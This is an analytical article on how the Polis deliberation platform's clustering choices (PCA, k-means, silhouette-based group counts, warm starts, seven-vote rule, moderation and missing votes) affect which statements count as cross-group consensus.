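Grossi points out that k-means can leave people far from their group's centre. Suppose, for example, that 60 people stand at position 0 on a line, 60 at position 4 and 10 at position 10. With two groups, k-means puts the ten with the people at 4, because this gives a total squared distance of 309, against 480 for merging the two large sets. The combined group's centre is at 4.9, less than one unit from the people at 4 and more than five from the ten. If 90% of the people at 4 approve of a statement and none of the ten do, the group's approval is still 77%. A third group would separate the ten, and the silhouette score would be higher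 with three groups, but a minority with more scattered positions might not stand out so clearly.

The fair clustering algorithms that Grossi points to use different definitions of fairness, which can conflict, so requiring fairness doesn't determine a single correct partition. One approach protects any set of people large enough to deserve its own group, meaning at least 1/*k* of all participants when there are *k* groups. With 130 people and two groups, that is 65 people, so it would not protect the ten. Another approach minimises the largest distance between any person and the centre of their group. It would give the ten their own group but merge the two large camps, so the bridging score would no longer reflect the main divide.

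### The warm start

Polis recalculates its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result (a "warm start"). According to Gelauff, it carries over the axes of the map, the centres of the clusters at both levels, and the counter that delays a change in the number of groups. This saves computing time and should also keep the live map from jumping around.

The PCA calculation starts with some direction and repeatedly turns it towards the one along which people are most spread out. It reaches the same result from almost any starting direction, unless two directions are nearly tied. K-means depends more on where it starts, because it stops at the first arrangement in which everyone is closest to the centre of their own group, even if a better arrangement exists.

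The bus-lane example has four equal sets of people: young urban, old urban, young rural and old rural. Early statements mostly divide urban people from rural people, so Polis forms an urban group and a rural one. Later statements mostly divide young from old, until young and old are 1.2 units apart on the map while urban and rural are only 1 unit apart. Two groups split by age would now fit better, since each person would be 0.5 units from their group's centre instead of 0.6. But k-means moves people only if another group's centre is closer than their own, and the other centre is about 1.2 units away, so the groups stay urban and rural.

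A fresh run on the same votes would be more likely to divide people into young and old groups. The statement about student debt has a minimum approval of 70% in the first pair of groups and 50% in the second. Its place on the list would therefore depend on which topic people discussed first.

### Why the votes alone don't give back the groups

The files that Polis exports include everyone's votes and the group that Polis last assigned to each participant, which is enough to recalculate the scores, as Blair and colleagues did. But the votes aren't enough to work out the groups, because the files leave out the earlier positions of the axes and centres and the times at which Polis updated them. The files also don't record when moderators rejected a statement, although Polis ignores the votes on it from then on. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups "in any meaningful way" and found several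 bugs in the code. When Gelauff clustered the final votes without the warm start, even the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

Another of Gelauff's tests kept the history of each conversation fixed and varied only the random starting point of the first PCA. With six draws for each of 180 conversations, the groups came out identical in 97.8% of cases. This is what one would expect if PCA finds the same axes from almost any start and everything after that follows fixed rules. Someone with all of the software's inputs could therefore reproduce its output nearly every time, but the exported files omit some of those inputs, namely the earlier results from which each update began.

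Developers can partly get around this while a conversation is still on a Polis server. Polis Community maintains Red Dwarf, a library that imitates the Polis procedure, and has added a function that takes the starting centres from Polis. The library's release notes also mention an earlier error that dropped the last participant's votes and made most PCA results slightly wrong. Small errors like this are hard to notice when an exact match isn't possible.

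Gelauff claims only that the reported groups depend on the path the clustering happened to take, not that a fresh clustering would be more correct. The paper advises organisers to run their own analysis once a conversation has closed. They would then choose the method deliberately, though they would still have to defend their choice.

### When different methods agree

Some data contain obvious groups. *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data* (Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of finding opinion groups in ordinary surveys. One method links people with similar answers into a network, then removes the links that carry the most traffic between different parts of it until the network splits into two communities. Another, hierarchical clustering, starts with individuals and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters, without using a network.

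They applied both methods to a 2018 survey on trust in science, institutions and vaccines, which covered more than 140 countries. The network method found two polarised groups in five of those countries. In the table, "overlap" is the share of people whom both methods put in the same group. The last column gives the overlap expected from two unrelated splits of the same sizes.

| Country | Network groups | Hierarchical groups | Overlap | Expected by chance |
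|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 327 and 129 | 326 and 130 | 98.5% | 59% |
| Congo | 191 and 165 | 209 and 147 | 93.3% | 51% |
| Nicaragua | 433 and 181 | 423 and 191 | 92.5% | 58% |
| Venezuela | 380 and 195 | 452 and 123 | 85.4% | 59% |
| Cameroon | 318 and 175 | 401 and 92 | 54.2% | 59% |

In Singapore the choice of method would hardly affect a bridging score. Only about seven people change groups, which could move approval in the smaller group by about three points. In Cameroon the two methods' groupings match no better than chance, so a statement could easily count as common ground under one method but not the other.

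Dinkelberg and colleagues conclude that the methods give consistent results, which seems fair for four of the five countries. In their simulations, with 100 respondents in two known groups, three methods also performed about equally well. All three found the groups when the two sets of answers lay far apart, and did worse as the answers overlapped more.

This is encouraging for conversations with one deep divide, such as the one about Uber. It is less so for typical Polis data, because the surveys had only a handful of questions and far fewer missing answers, and the five countries were the ones where the network method had already found a clear split. Blair and colleagues add some evidence from three datasets of complete approval votes on posters and university tutorials, each with 60 to 82 voters. The Polis procedure produced rankings close to those of the two scores that don't rely on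 a single partition, though it picked a different winner in one dataset.

### Other methods in use

Several platforms have already moved away from the original Polis code. According to Gelauff, the Red Dwarf library now computes the opinion groups for both Agora, a platform similar to Polis, and Voxit, which Finland uses nationally. Its package page, *red dwarf*, lists PCA and k-means as part of the standard installation and PaCMAP, LocalMAP and HDBSCAN as optional extras. Gelauff notes that Agora offers methods beyond the one Polis uses.

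UMAP, PaCMAP and LocalMAP are designed to keep people whose overall votes are similar close together on the map, so a small minority that votes alike is more likely to show up than on a PCA map. But the distances between clumps mean less, and an even spread of opinion can break into clumps that look like real groups. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) describes a case from genetics in which people circulated a UMAP figure online to support spurious claims about "genetic racial groups". It argues that UMAP is opaque to people who don't know the mathematics behind it, which makes such claims harder to discuss.

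Leiden finds sets of people with more links among themselves than expected by chance, and it doesn't need a projection. The analyst doesn't choose the number of groups directly, but can usually influence it through a resolution setting that makes the groups larger or smaller. HDBSCAN forms groups where many people are close together and leaves everyone else without a group. That avoids forcing isolated people into a camp, but a product or minimum over the groups would then leave out their votes, which is a serious drawback for a score that should protect minorities.

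No published study appears to run these methods on the same Polis votes and compare the resulting consensus lists. The closest experiment Gelauff cites is a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries produced by Polis and two other algorithms. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by the one from Polis. The trial compared whole approaches to summarising a debate, so it can't show what would happen if Polis kept its score and replaced only k-means or PCA.

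The Computational Democracy Project says it is unlikely to add any newer clustering method to the live software without carefully weighing the trade-offs. A framework for weighing them is one of its main goals.

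## Who decides how many groups there are?

In Polis, the software, not the participants or organisers, sets the number of opinion groups. It divides the map into two groups, then three, and so on, and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score. But the developers decided which numbers it can try, and they didn't include one group as an option.

### The rule in the code

Small and colleagues mention only that Polis tries two to five groups. Gelauff found a more specific rule in the code, where the largest number tried is

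min(5, 2 + floor(count / 12)).

"Floor" means rounding down. The count is the number of points that k-means has to sort, which are the small clusters from the first run of k-means (at most 100), not the participants. But with fewer than 100 participants, nearly everyone is their own small cluster, so the count is close to the number of people on the map.

| Count | Numbers of groups that Polis compares |
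|---|---|
| Under 12 | 2 only |
| 12 to 23 | 2 and 3 |
| 24 to 35 | 2 to 4 |
| 36 or more | 2 to 5 |

A meeting of 30 people can therefore have at most four groups. The rule keeps the software from splitting a handful of people into five groups, but it sets no minimum group size.

The number of groups changes only after a new number has fit the votes best for four updates in a row. If a conversation closes after the third, its results still use the old number, even though the new one fits the final votes better.

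### When two and three groups are almost tied

Suppose three sets of people, A, B and C, are the same size. On average, two people from the same set are 1 unit apart on the map, and people in C are 10 units from everyone in A and B. Let *D* be the average distance between people in A and people in B.

With three groups, someone in A is 1 unit from their own group and *D* units from the nearest other one, so their silhouette is 1 − 1/*D*. With two groups, A and B are merged, so the person's average distance to their own group is (1 + *D*)/2. The other group is 10 units away, so their silhouette is 1 − (1 + *D*)/20. People in B have the same silhouettes as people in A, and people in C score 0.9 either way. The two divisions tie when *D* is 4.

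| Distance between A and B | Average silhouette, two groups | Average silhouette, three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.803 | 0.796 |
| 4.0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 4.1 | 0.797 | 0.804 |

Very few votes can decide this. Suppose the 4 units come from 16 statements on which A and B take opposite sides. Distance grows with the square root of the number of such statements, so with 15 it would be 3.87 and Polis would choose two groups, while with 17 it would be 4.12 and Polis would choose three. If 90% of A and 30% of B approve of some other statement, B's objection is visible with three groups, but with two, A and B are merged into one group with 60% approval.

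The four-in-a-row rule stops the map from flickering between different numbers of groups, but it can't determine which number is right. If each update chose between two tied numbers at random, the one not on display would need 30 updates on average to win four times in a row. In practice, successive updates share most of their votes, so a lead usually lasts longer than it would by chance, but the number of groups shown can still depend on when voting stopped.

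Margins this small occur in practice. *Opinion Formation in a Spatially Constrained Coevolving Nonlinear Voter Model* (2026) uses k-means to sort the outcomes of a simulated opinion model into types. The silhouette score was 0.516 for four types and 0.521 for five. The researchers used five but did not take the result as evidence that the number of types was sharply determined. Given the same scores, Polis would also choose five, but it would not include that caveat.

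### Reported and recomputed numbers

When Gelauff reclustered the final votes without the warm start, the range of candidates stayed the same, but results with four or five groups became more common.

| | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis | 85 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 114 |
| Recomputed from the final votes | 70 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 112 |

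The two group counts agreed in 70 of the 112 conversations where Gelauff had both. The recomputation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Even where the counts agree, the groups may contain different people, so the partitions probably differ more than the table shows.

Gelauff doesn't claim that the recomputed numbers are better, and doesn't explain why most of the changes are upward. One plausible reason is that a young conversation has too few participants for more than two groups, so it starts with two, and a larger number must then score best four times in a row to replace it. Another is that k-means can get stuck in more poor arrangements when it has more centres to place, so a warm start could preserve a poor division into five and lower its silhouette.

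Twelve of the recomputed conversations ended at five groups, the maximum the code tried, and some of them might have had a higher silhouette score with six. Gelauff's claim that only the minimum of two ever constrains the number of groups therefore seems too strong. Gelauff bases it on the fact that all the conversations were large enough for the full range up to five.

The number of groups matters partly because people read so much into it. Gelauff says that facilitators' reports, press coverage and research papers all tend to lead with it, as if it were a finding about the public.

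### Why Polis never finds a single group

The candidate group counts start at two, so the selection can't return one group. (Gelauff notes that an exported file can list a single group, but none of the 114 in the table does.) Lowering the minimum to one wouldn't help, because calculating the silhouette requires a second group for comparison. *Continuous-time multivariate analysis* (2023) gives statistician Peter Rousseeuw's original definition, which covers only divisions into more than one cluster.

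A Polis report shows at least two camps whether or not the public is divided. Suppose 1,000 people respond to 50 statements by tossing a coin, and Polis chooses two groups. Nobody has an opinion, but PCA still finds the direction in which the votes happen to vary most, and k-means splits people by their position along it. The two groups would differ by about 11 percentage points on the average statement, compared with only two or three for halves drawn at random.

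The gap is this large because the same votes are used to form the groups and to measure how far apart they are. Polis also uses the votes twice when it lists the statements that set a group apart. Small and colleagues describe selecting these statements with something close to Fisher's exact test, a standard check of whether two groups differ by more than chance. But the test is valid only if the groups were formed without using the votes being tested. A gap of 11 points between two groups of 500 easily passes the test, so Polis would list characteristic opinions even for the groups of coin-tossers.

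A gap of this size between two equal groups changes the bridging score only a little. The greater harm is probably to how participants see each other, since the map would show them as belonging to one of two sides.

One defence of opinion groups is that they are useful even if they don't match natural divisions among participants. The Computational Democracy Project describes them as a way to think about a handful of groups instead of thousands of participants. This is a fair reason to use groups to summarise opinions, and dividing participants whose opinions are evenly spread can still show which views tend to go together. It is a weaker defence of a score meant to reward agreement across real divides.

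Other criteria, such as the gap statistic, can return one group. The gap statistic compares how spread out people are within their groups with how spread out they would be if the data had no clusters, and this comparison also works for a single group. But it can disagree sharply with the silhouette. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of Reddit users, tried two to ten groups. The silhouette was highest at two, while the gap statistic pointed to ten. The researchers found two groups uninformative and settled on five as a compromise. Switching to the gap statistic would let Polis report an undivided public, but it could also change the number of groups in divided conversations.

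### What Kleinberg's theorem rules out

One might hope for a rule that finds the right number of groups in any data. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved that no rule can meet three simple conditions at once:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** every possible partition is the result for some set of distances, including one group with everyone in it.
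- **Consistency:** moving members of the same group closer together, and members of different groups further apart, doesn't change the groups.

Part of the conflict concerns undivided publics. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) shows that a clustering rule that satisfies scale invariance and consistency can't find one group in some datasets and several in others.

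Suppose such a rule finds one group in conversation X and two in conversation Y, which has the same number of people. Shrinking all the distances in Y until the largest is smaller than the smallest distance in X changes only the scale, so the rule must still find two groups. But moving everyone in X closer together can also produce the shrunken Y. Since everyone in X belongs to the same group, consistency requires the rule to find one group in the shrunken Y, which contradicts the first result.

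A rule that can recognise an undivided public must therefore give up scale invariance or consistency. Losing either would matter little when grouping people by opinion. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, call consistency arguably the most contentious of the three, because pulling a group's members closer together can reveal two tighter groups inside it.

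In the example with A, B and C, Polis merges A and B when they are 3.9 apart. If people within each set move from 1 unit apart to 0.9, the silhouette becomes 0.810 for two groups and 0.816 for three, so Polis separates A and B. This breaks consistency, because only distances within groups changed and they got smaller, but the split also seems like the right response.

Scale invariance isn't essential here either. It makes sense for distances in metres or miles, where the unit is arbitrary, but a disagreement on a vote means the same thing in every conversation. A rule could recognise two camps only if they differ by at least 20 points on the average statement, though someone would have to justify that threshold.

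The theorem doesn't rule out fixing *k* in advance. A method that always returns two groups fails richness by design, but Kleinberg showed that such a method can satisfy the other two conditions. Single linkage satisfies both if it repeatedly joins the two groups that contain the closest pair of people until *k* groups remain. This doesn't make single linkage suitable for bridging, because it often produces one huge group and a few very small ones. K-means fails consistency even with *k* fixed.

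The theorem concerns rules that must work on all possible data, so a particular conversation can still have a clear number of groups. Some real data contain two camps that almost any method would find.

Kuroda and colleagues show that the conflict goes away if the output is a hierarchy, with small groups nested inside larger ones. The hierarchy can keep A and B together at one level and separate them at the next. Infinitely many methods satisfy their versions of the conditions. These methods can disagree, but any finite collection of them agrees on groups that are sufficiently well separated. However, computing a product or a minimum for bridging still requires choosing a level of the hierarchy, which again means choosing how many groups there are.

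### Leaving the number to an analyst

Survey researchers often choose the number of groups themselves. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, sorts Americans into political types by their answers to questions about values. Its June 2026 edition has nine groups based on 30 questions. In *Appendix B*, the methods note, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) explain that they looked at solutions with different numbers of groups. They wanted groups that were cohesive, distinct from one another, large enough to analyse and meaningful in substance. A silhouette score measures at most the first two of these qualities.

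The researchers warn that decisions during the analysis can have a "dramatic impact" on the result, and that even the order of the respondents can matter. They therefore ran each model several times and compared different specifications. The models differed but shared key features, and the researchers chose the final one partly because it represented the general pattern. They do not report how many people would change groups under another model.

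They also formed the groups using only registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, then assigned everyone else to the group they most resembled. This sharpened the distinctions between the groups, so the nine types probably look more separate than they would if they had been formed from the whole public.

This kind of judgement works well for describing a population, and Kiley and colleagues are open about it. It is riskier when the groups determine which statements count as consensus. An organiser who wants a particular statement to pass could try two, three, four and five groups, then find substantive reasons for whichever number suits them. Polis's automatic rule at least prevents that. Organisers who run their own analysis afterwards, as Gelauff advises, could avoid the problem by fixing the number of groups before voting starts or by publishing the consensus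 list for every number. The list for one group already exists as the ranking by overall approval.

Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, always use two groups. They define polarisation as division into two opposed camps, so they don't need to estimate the number of groups from the data. They also run k-means from 1,000 random starts, which makes a poor division much less likely than with a single start.

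The method forces every society into two groups, then measures how divided they are. "Separation" is the average distance between the two groups' mean positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Dispersion" measures disagreement within the groups, and "Equality-of-Size" is 1 for an even split and lower for an uneven one (a 70–30 split gets 0.88). In US election surveys, Separation rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, while the other two measures barely changed. Across 247 samples from 105 countries, Separation averaged 0.18.

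Clustering on three dimensions, on two, and on the full set of answers produced polarisation scores that correlated with each other at 0.995 or higher. This suggests that the projection had little effect on those scores. However, individual people can change groups while the polarisation score stays the same, and a bridging score depends on who is in which group.

Polis could publish a similar measure of separation next to its groups, so that readers could tell two hostile camps from a single crowd that the clustering had split in half. The measure would need a baseline, because separation isn't zero even when there are no camps. If 1,500 people answered 14 questions at random on a five-point scale, Young and colleagues' measure would be roughly 0.13. The American figures are well above that, but the international average is not far from it. Polis could get a baseline for a conversation by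 shuffling the votes on each statement among the people who voted on it and clustering again. If the real groups were no further apart than the shuffled ones, the votes would not justify reporting two camps.

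## What happens when participants, votes or statements change?

The consensus list can change when the votes change, as well as when the same votes are analysed differently. In a live conversation, new people arrive, most leave after a few minutes, and the list of statements keeps growing. Any of these can raise or lower a bridging score even if nobody changes their mind.

### Newcomers

Suppose group A has 60 people, of whom 80% approve of a statement, and group B has 40, of whom 70% approve. Then 30 newcomers arrive, and only 20% of them approve. Overall approval falls from 76% to 63% whichever group they join, but the bridging score depends on which group that is.

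| Where the newcomers land | Group A | Group B | Third group | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they arrive | 80% | 70% | – | 70% | 0.56 |
| In group A | 60% | 70% | – | 60% | 0.42 |
| In group B | 80% | 49% | – | 49% | 0.39 |
| In a group of their own | 80% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 0.11 |

(This assumes that the original 100 people stay in their groups. In practice the newcomers may also shift the boundary between A and B.)

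Both scores give every group equal weight, so the size of a third group doesn't affect how much it lowers them. Ten newcomers with 20% approval would also bring the minimum down to 20%, although overall approval would only fall to 71%. If the newcomers join B instead, their number matters because their votes are averaged with those of the 40 people already there.

Newcomers can block a statement more easily than they can promote one. If all 30 approve the statement and form their own group, the minimum stays at 70% and the product at 0.56. They can raise the minimum only if they join B, the less favourable group, and for that they must vote like B's members on other statements.

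Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang has argued that this kind of system gives people no reason to mobilise supporters, because if a thousand people vote in exactly the same way, "it will just be a dot" on the map. A notice on *UberX 自用車載客*, vTaiwan's page for the Uber conversation, also says that the system isn't meant to count people and that it shows people with the same opinions as a single point.

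This is true of the picture, but each of the thousand people still has a row in the vote matrix. If Polis puts them in group B and they all reject the statement, B's approval drops from 70% to 3%. If they form their own group, they can keep the score low for any statement they dislike. They can also change the map. A statement that splits 100 people evenly has a variance of 1, but its variance falls to 0.17 once another 1,000 people have all agreed with it. The original divide may then disappear from the map, and statements that failed because of it may pass. A thousand extra supporters therefore help a campaign little if they join a friendly group, but they can help it a good deal if they form a new group or change the map.

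Recruitment therefore matters mainly because it affects which groups appear. Inviting twice as many people like those in group A changes neither score if the groups stay the same, but inviting more people from a community that was too small to form a group can change both. Small and colleagues report that the organisers of the Uber conversation invited groups of taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and paid for Facebook posts to reach people of different regions and genders. The organisers stopped recruiting when they judged that enough people had taken part.

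The relative sizes of opinion groups can change a lot during a conversation. According to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the pro-Uber group after a few days. Later estimates from the vote data put the two at 410 and 398 people. The change in size alone wouldn't have affected the bridging scores, but the people joining and switching groups who caused it could have.

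### Organised entry

Because Polis is easy to join, one person can easily take part twice. Gelauff notes that Polis tracks people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears their cookies may count as a new participant. The median first session lasts a little under four minutes and produces about 30 votes. At that pace, the seven votes usually needed to appear on the map take about a minute. A convener (the person or organisation running the conversation) can make repeat participation harder by requiring people to log in.

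Evidence of actual campaigns is limited. Gelauff excluded two of 271 conversations over concerns about vote integrity. This suggests blatant manipulation is uncommon, though a well-organised campaign of real people might look like any other opinion group.

In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng retell a case from a Danish consultation about schools, which took place on Facebook instead of Polis. Unionised teachers who objected to the consultation "bombed" the page with negative messages. The researchers running the exercise mapped the debate by linking hashtags that appeared in the same posts, and on their map the teachers' protest looked like one theme among many. The teachers gained little from their numbers, much as Tang would predict. But the map also hid an important group's rejection of the whole process, because a method that ignores numbers can't distinguish a few people repeating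 themselves from a profession-wide protest.

### The seven-vote rule

Polis normally leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes, because Small and colleagues wanted to stop them from clumping together in the middle of the map. They call the number "somewhat arbitrary", though they tuned it through experience. According to Gelauff, people with fewer than seven votes are still included if they had at some point voted on every statement then available, and there is an exception for very small conversations.

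The rule excludes many people. In the Uber conversation, 1,238 participants remained from an original total of close to 2,000, according to Small and colleagues, or 1,737, according to Moats and Tseng. The analysis therefore left out between 29% and 38% of participants. In Gelauff's data, at least a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and only about 8% came back for a second.

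People without a group don't affect the groups' approval rates. Suppose that, in the original example, another 20 people reject the statement but each vote on only five others, so Polis doesn't place them in a group. Approval among everyone who voted falls from 76% to 63%, but the minimum across groups stays at 70%. If each then votes on one more statement, on any topic, and Polis places them in group B, the minimum falls to 47%.

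Lowering the threshold would count more people but place them less reliably. The software could instead keep the threshold for drawing the map and assign the others to the nearest group afterwards, but their group labels would be uncertain because they are the people whose views it has the least data on.

### Why most of the matrix is empty

Most participants see only some of the statements. Early participants can't vote on statements submitted after they leave unless they return, and those who arrive late find more statements than they are willing to read.

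People vote only slightly more in conversations with more statements. Gelauff estimates that a conversation with 10% more statements gets about 2% more votes per participant. By that estimate, doubling the number of statements would go with about 14% more votes per participant. An observation rate (the share of participant-statement pairs with a vote) of 30% would then fall to 17%. The estimate comes from comparing conversations, not from an experiment, so differences in topic or audience may explain part of it.

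Conveners have a lot of influence over what share of the statements participants vote on. In 48 of the conversations Gelauff studied, they kept the list of statements short enough that the median participant voted on 93% of those available. In 64 others, they let the list grow, and the median participant voted on 15%. People spent the same time in both kinds of conversation and cast slightly more votes when the list was short (33 versus 27).

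The missing votes are also not a random sample, because Polis is more likely to show statements that earlier voters agreed with. Gelauff calculates that, other things being equal, a statement is 121 times as likely to be shown next if its first ten voters all agreed with it than if they all disagreed. If the first ten voters all belong to the group that dislikes a statement, the other group may rarely see it.

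Polis has not always routed statements this way. Until January 2018 it gave all statements the same odds of being shown, and between March 2025 and July 2026 a bug had the same effect. Two conversations with the same participants and statements could therefore have different gaps in their data, depending on when they ran.

### What missing votes do to the ranking

To measure the effect of missing votes, Blair and colleagues deleted votes from complete sets of approval ballots from the French presidential elections of 2002 (2,597 voters, 16 candidates) and 2007 (2,836 voters, 12 candidates). For each score, they ranked the candidates using the full ballots, then ranked them again using between 5% and 95% of the votes, in steps of five percentage points. They ran 20 trials for every combination of election, share of votes kept and deletion method, and used Kendall's correlation to compare each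 ranking with the one from the full data.

They deleted votes in two ways. The first gave every vote the same chance of being kept, and the second kept only votes on the candidates that a simulation of Polis's routing showed to each voter.

When votes were deleted at random, the Polis ranking got noticeably worse once fewer than half remained. Simulated routing made it worse still, and at low observation rates its correlation with the full ranking was negative in both elections, meaning that more pairs of candidates were in the wrong order than in the right one. Two scores that Blair and colleagues designed to avoid relying on a single partition stayed close to their own full-data rankings throughout. The researchers suggest that the Polis score probably did worse because it depends on one clustering step, which becomes unreliable when votes are scarce. They note that the median observation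 rate in a public collection of Polis datasets is 15.5%, well inside the range where the score failed.

That comparison probably overstates the problem for real conversations, because the 2007 data covers only 12 candidates. With 15% of the votes, the average voter has judged fewer than two of them. At the same rate, the average participant in a Polis conversation with 128 statements, the median number in Gelauff's data, has cast about 19 votes.

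The seven-vote rule makes the difference much larger. Blair and colleagues describe applying it in their version of the Polis procedure. Under random deletion, the number of voters who would still have seven votes is easy to work out:

| Votes kept | 2002 election | 2007 election |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,597 | 2,836 |
| 50% | about 2,010 | about 1,100 |
| 25% | about 210 | about 40 |
| 15% | about 15 | about 2 |

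At 5%, the rule would usually leave nobody to cluster, so it can't have been strictly followed at the lowest rates, at least. If it was followed at the other rates, much of the decline comes from excluding nearly all the voters, which wouldn't happen in a conversation with a hundred statements.

Smoothing may partly explain the negative correlations. Polis estimates a group's approval at one half when none of its members have voted, and none of the candidates whose approval rates the paper lists reached 50%. If four out of ten people in a group approve of a popular candidate, the estimate is 5 / 12, or 42%, which is lower than the 50% given to an unpopular candidate whom nobody in the group has judged. Routing makes this more likely because it shows unpopular candidates to fewer people. It should happen less often in real Polis conversations, because most statements there are popular. Gelauff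 found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement.

Two further tests only partly support the main result. When Blair and colleagues checked how often each score still identified the right winner, the Polis score did much worse than both alternatives in 2007, but about as well as one of them in 2002. They also repeated the experiment on three small electorates of 60, 65 and 82 voters. The Polis score still did worse than the others overall, though by a smaller gap, and it often missed the winner among the 65 voters.

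The experiment shows that a ranking built on one clustering is more fragile than one that averages over many. It is unclear how fragile the single-clustering ranking is at 15.5% in an actual conversation. A better test would need complete votes on a hundred or more statements, which are hard to get from volunteers.

### Seed statements and the first divide

The statements on the list determine which disagreements PCA can find. The convener usually writes some of them before anyone else votes. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, conveners wrote a median of 23 opening seed statements, and one wrote 142. In the median conversation, these made up 17.6% of all statements by the end.

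Seeds probably influence the map more than this share suggests. They are available from the start, so they have more time to collect votes. They are also more divisive, with disagreements making up 29% of votes on opening seeds and 17% of votes on participants' statements. If a typical seed and a typical participant's statement had these rates and nobody passed, their variances would be 0.83 and 0.56, so the seed would have about one and a half times as much influence on the axes.

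In 61% of the conversations, conveners also added seeds later. The median addition was nine statements, but one convener added 1,247.

The convener of the Uber conversation made choices that could affect the groups before anyone voted. The opening question was whether UberX should have to follow the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng observe that this was a yes-or-no question, which may have made two opposing camps likely from the start. The moderator's first statements included "I am a Taxi driver" and "I have used Uber app/service", which describe the voter instead of expressing an opinion. Small and colleagues list similar statements, about having used Uber abroad or paid its higher peak prices, among those most characteristic of the pro-Uber group. If the clustering includes such statements, the groups partly reflect voters' backgrounds as well as their opinions.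 Polis now lets conveners mark them as background information and leaves them out of the clustering.

Moats and Tseng also followed the groups day by day, using data that a Polis data scientist had recomputed. There were four groups on the first official day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. By then, statements such as "Uber is of better quality than a taxi" had begun to appear, which made a simple split for and against Uber easier to see. But participants and statements were both changing, so we can't tell from the sequence which change reduced the number of groups.

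A single statement can apparently move people between groups too. Tang recalls one that presented Uber as a way for drivers to work with several fleets instead of being tied to one. It brought another 2% of participants into the pro-Uber group, including some taxi drivers. Two percent of the 1,238 people on the final map would be about 25. Adding 25 people to a group of 400 could change its approval of another statement by at most about six points, which matters mainly for statements close to a threshold.

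### How duplicates turn the map

Near-duplicates can have a much larger effect, because PCA adds up the variance of statements that split people in the same way. In the invented conversation about road pricing, housing and disability access, disability access was missing from the map because its 25 statements had a combined variance of 9, against 20 for road pricing and 15 for housing. Now suppose people keep submitting reworded versions of the disability statements, and everyone votes on them as they did on the originals.

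| Disability statements | Variance | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.0 | Road pricing (20) | Housing (15) |
| 42 | 15.1 | Road pricing (20) | Disability access |
| 56 | 20.2 | Disability access | Road pricing (20) |

Seventeen duplicates are enough to remove housing from the map, and 31 make disability access the main axis. The 10% in the minority on that issue then form groups of their own. Without anyone changing their opinion, approval of a statement that they all reject can go from about 81% in every group to zero in theirs.

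In this example, the duplicates protect a minority that the map had hidden, but the housing divide disappears at the same time, so people who disagree about housing lose the same protection. The minority gained its place on the map through repetition, and a determined lobby could do the same.

Real duplicates usually have less effect, since few people vote on all of them. Missing votes filled in with the average add no variance, so a statement that half the participants have voted on adds about half as much variance as one that everyone has voted on. Early duplicates therefore have more effect than late ones, since more people vote on them.

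Small and colleagues acknowledge that people submit more duplicates as a conversation grows. They suggest showing participants similar statements while they type, as some question-and-answer sites do. Conveners also create near-duplicates, because Polis doesn't let them edit statements. To fix a typo, they have to reject the original and submit a new version. The exported data don't record which statement replaced which. Gelauff looked for signs of replacement and found that 9.8% of the seeds added during a conversation closely resembled an earlier participant's statement, while only 0.2% resembled a later one. In Gelauff's initial simulations, accounting for these replacements could change the clustering "quite a bit".

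### What moderators remove

Moderators can keep one issue from dominating the map by rejecting statements that repeat others. In the Uber conversation, they removed about half of the nearly 200 statements for being unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. But moderators have to decide what counts as repetition. Ten statements about passenger safety may be ten versions of one idea, or they may cover insurance, driver checks and vehicle inspections. Merging them makes safety count for less in forming the groups.

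Gelauff found that conveners rejected about 45% of the statements that participants submitted. Polis ignores the votes already cast on rejected statements. There were 180,944 such votes, and 89% of them came from people other than the statement's author.

Moderators don't seem to target controversial statements. Participants agreed with rejected statements nine percentage points less often than with other statements in the same conversation that had as many votes, but most of the difference came from passes rather than disagreements. That fits a policy of removing unclear or off-topic statements. But Gelauff could make this comparison only for the 1,212 rejected statements with at least ten votes from other people, roughly 7% of all rejected statements. Moderators removed most of the others before they had enough votes to tell whether they were divisive.

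Rewording a statement can matter as much as removing it. Moats and Tseng report that on the second day of the Uber conversation, the moderator deleted four statements, three of them long complaints that Uber was operating illegally. A shorter statement, which they think the moderator probably wrote as a replacement, said that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens didn't need to give their opinions. It ended with more negative votes than any other statement. Voters might have rejected the originals too, but the version they voted on both called for action against Uber and dismissed the consultation they were taking part in.

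### Votes that nobody cast

Polis records everyone who submits a statement as agreeing with it, without asking them. This is usually a fair guess, but people may submit a view they oppose to see how others react.

Gelauff tried to estimate how often the guess is wrong. For each participant's statement, the method looked at how the author had voted on earlier statements and how closely votes on those correlated with votes on the new one. If people who voted like the author mostly rejected the new statement, the method classed the author as likely to disagree with it. About half of the 14,105 statements had enough data for a prediction, and the method predicted disagreement for 18.5% of that half. The predictions were only slightly more favourable for authors' own statements than for the next ones they voted on. Some of the predicted disagreements are surely wrong, since people don't always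 agree with those who usually vote like them, so the true share could be well below 18.5%.

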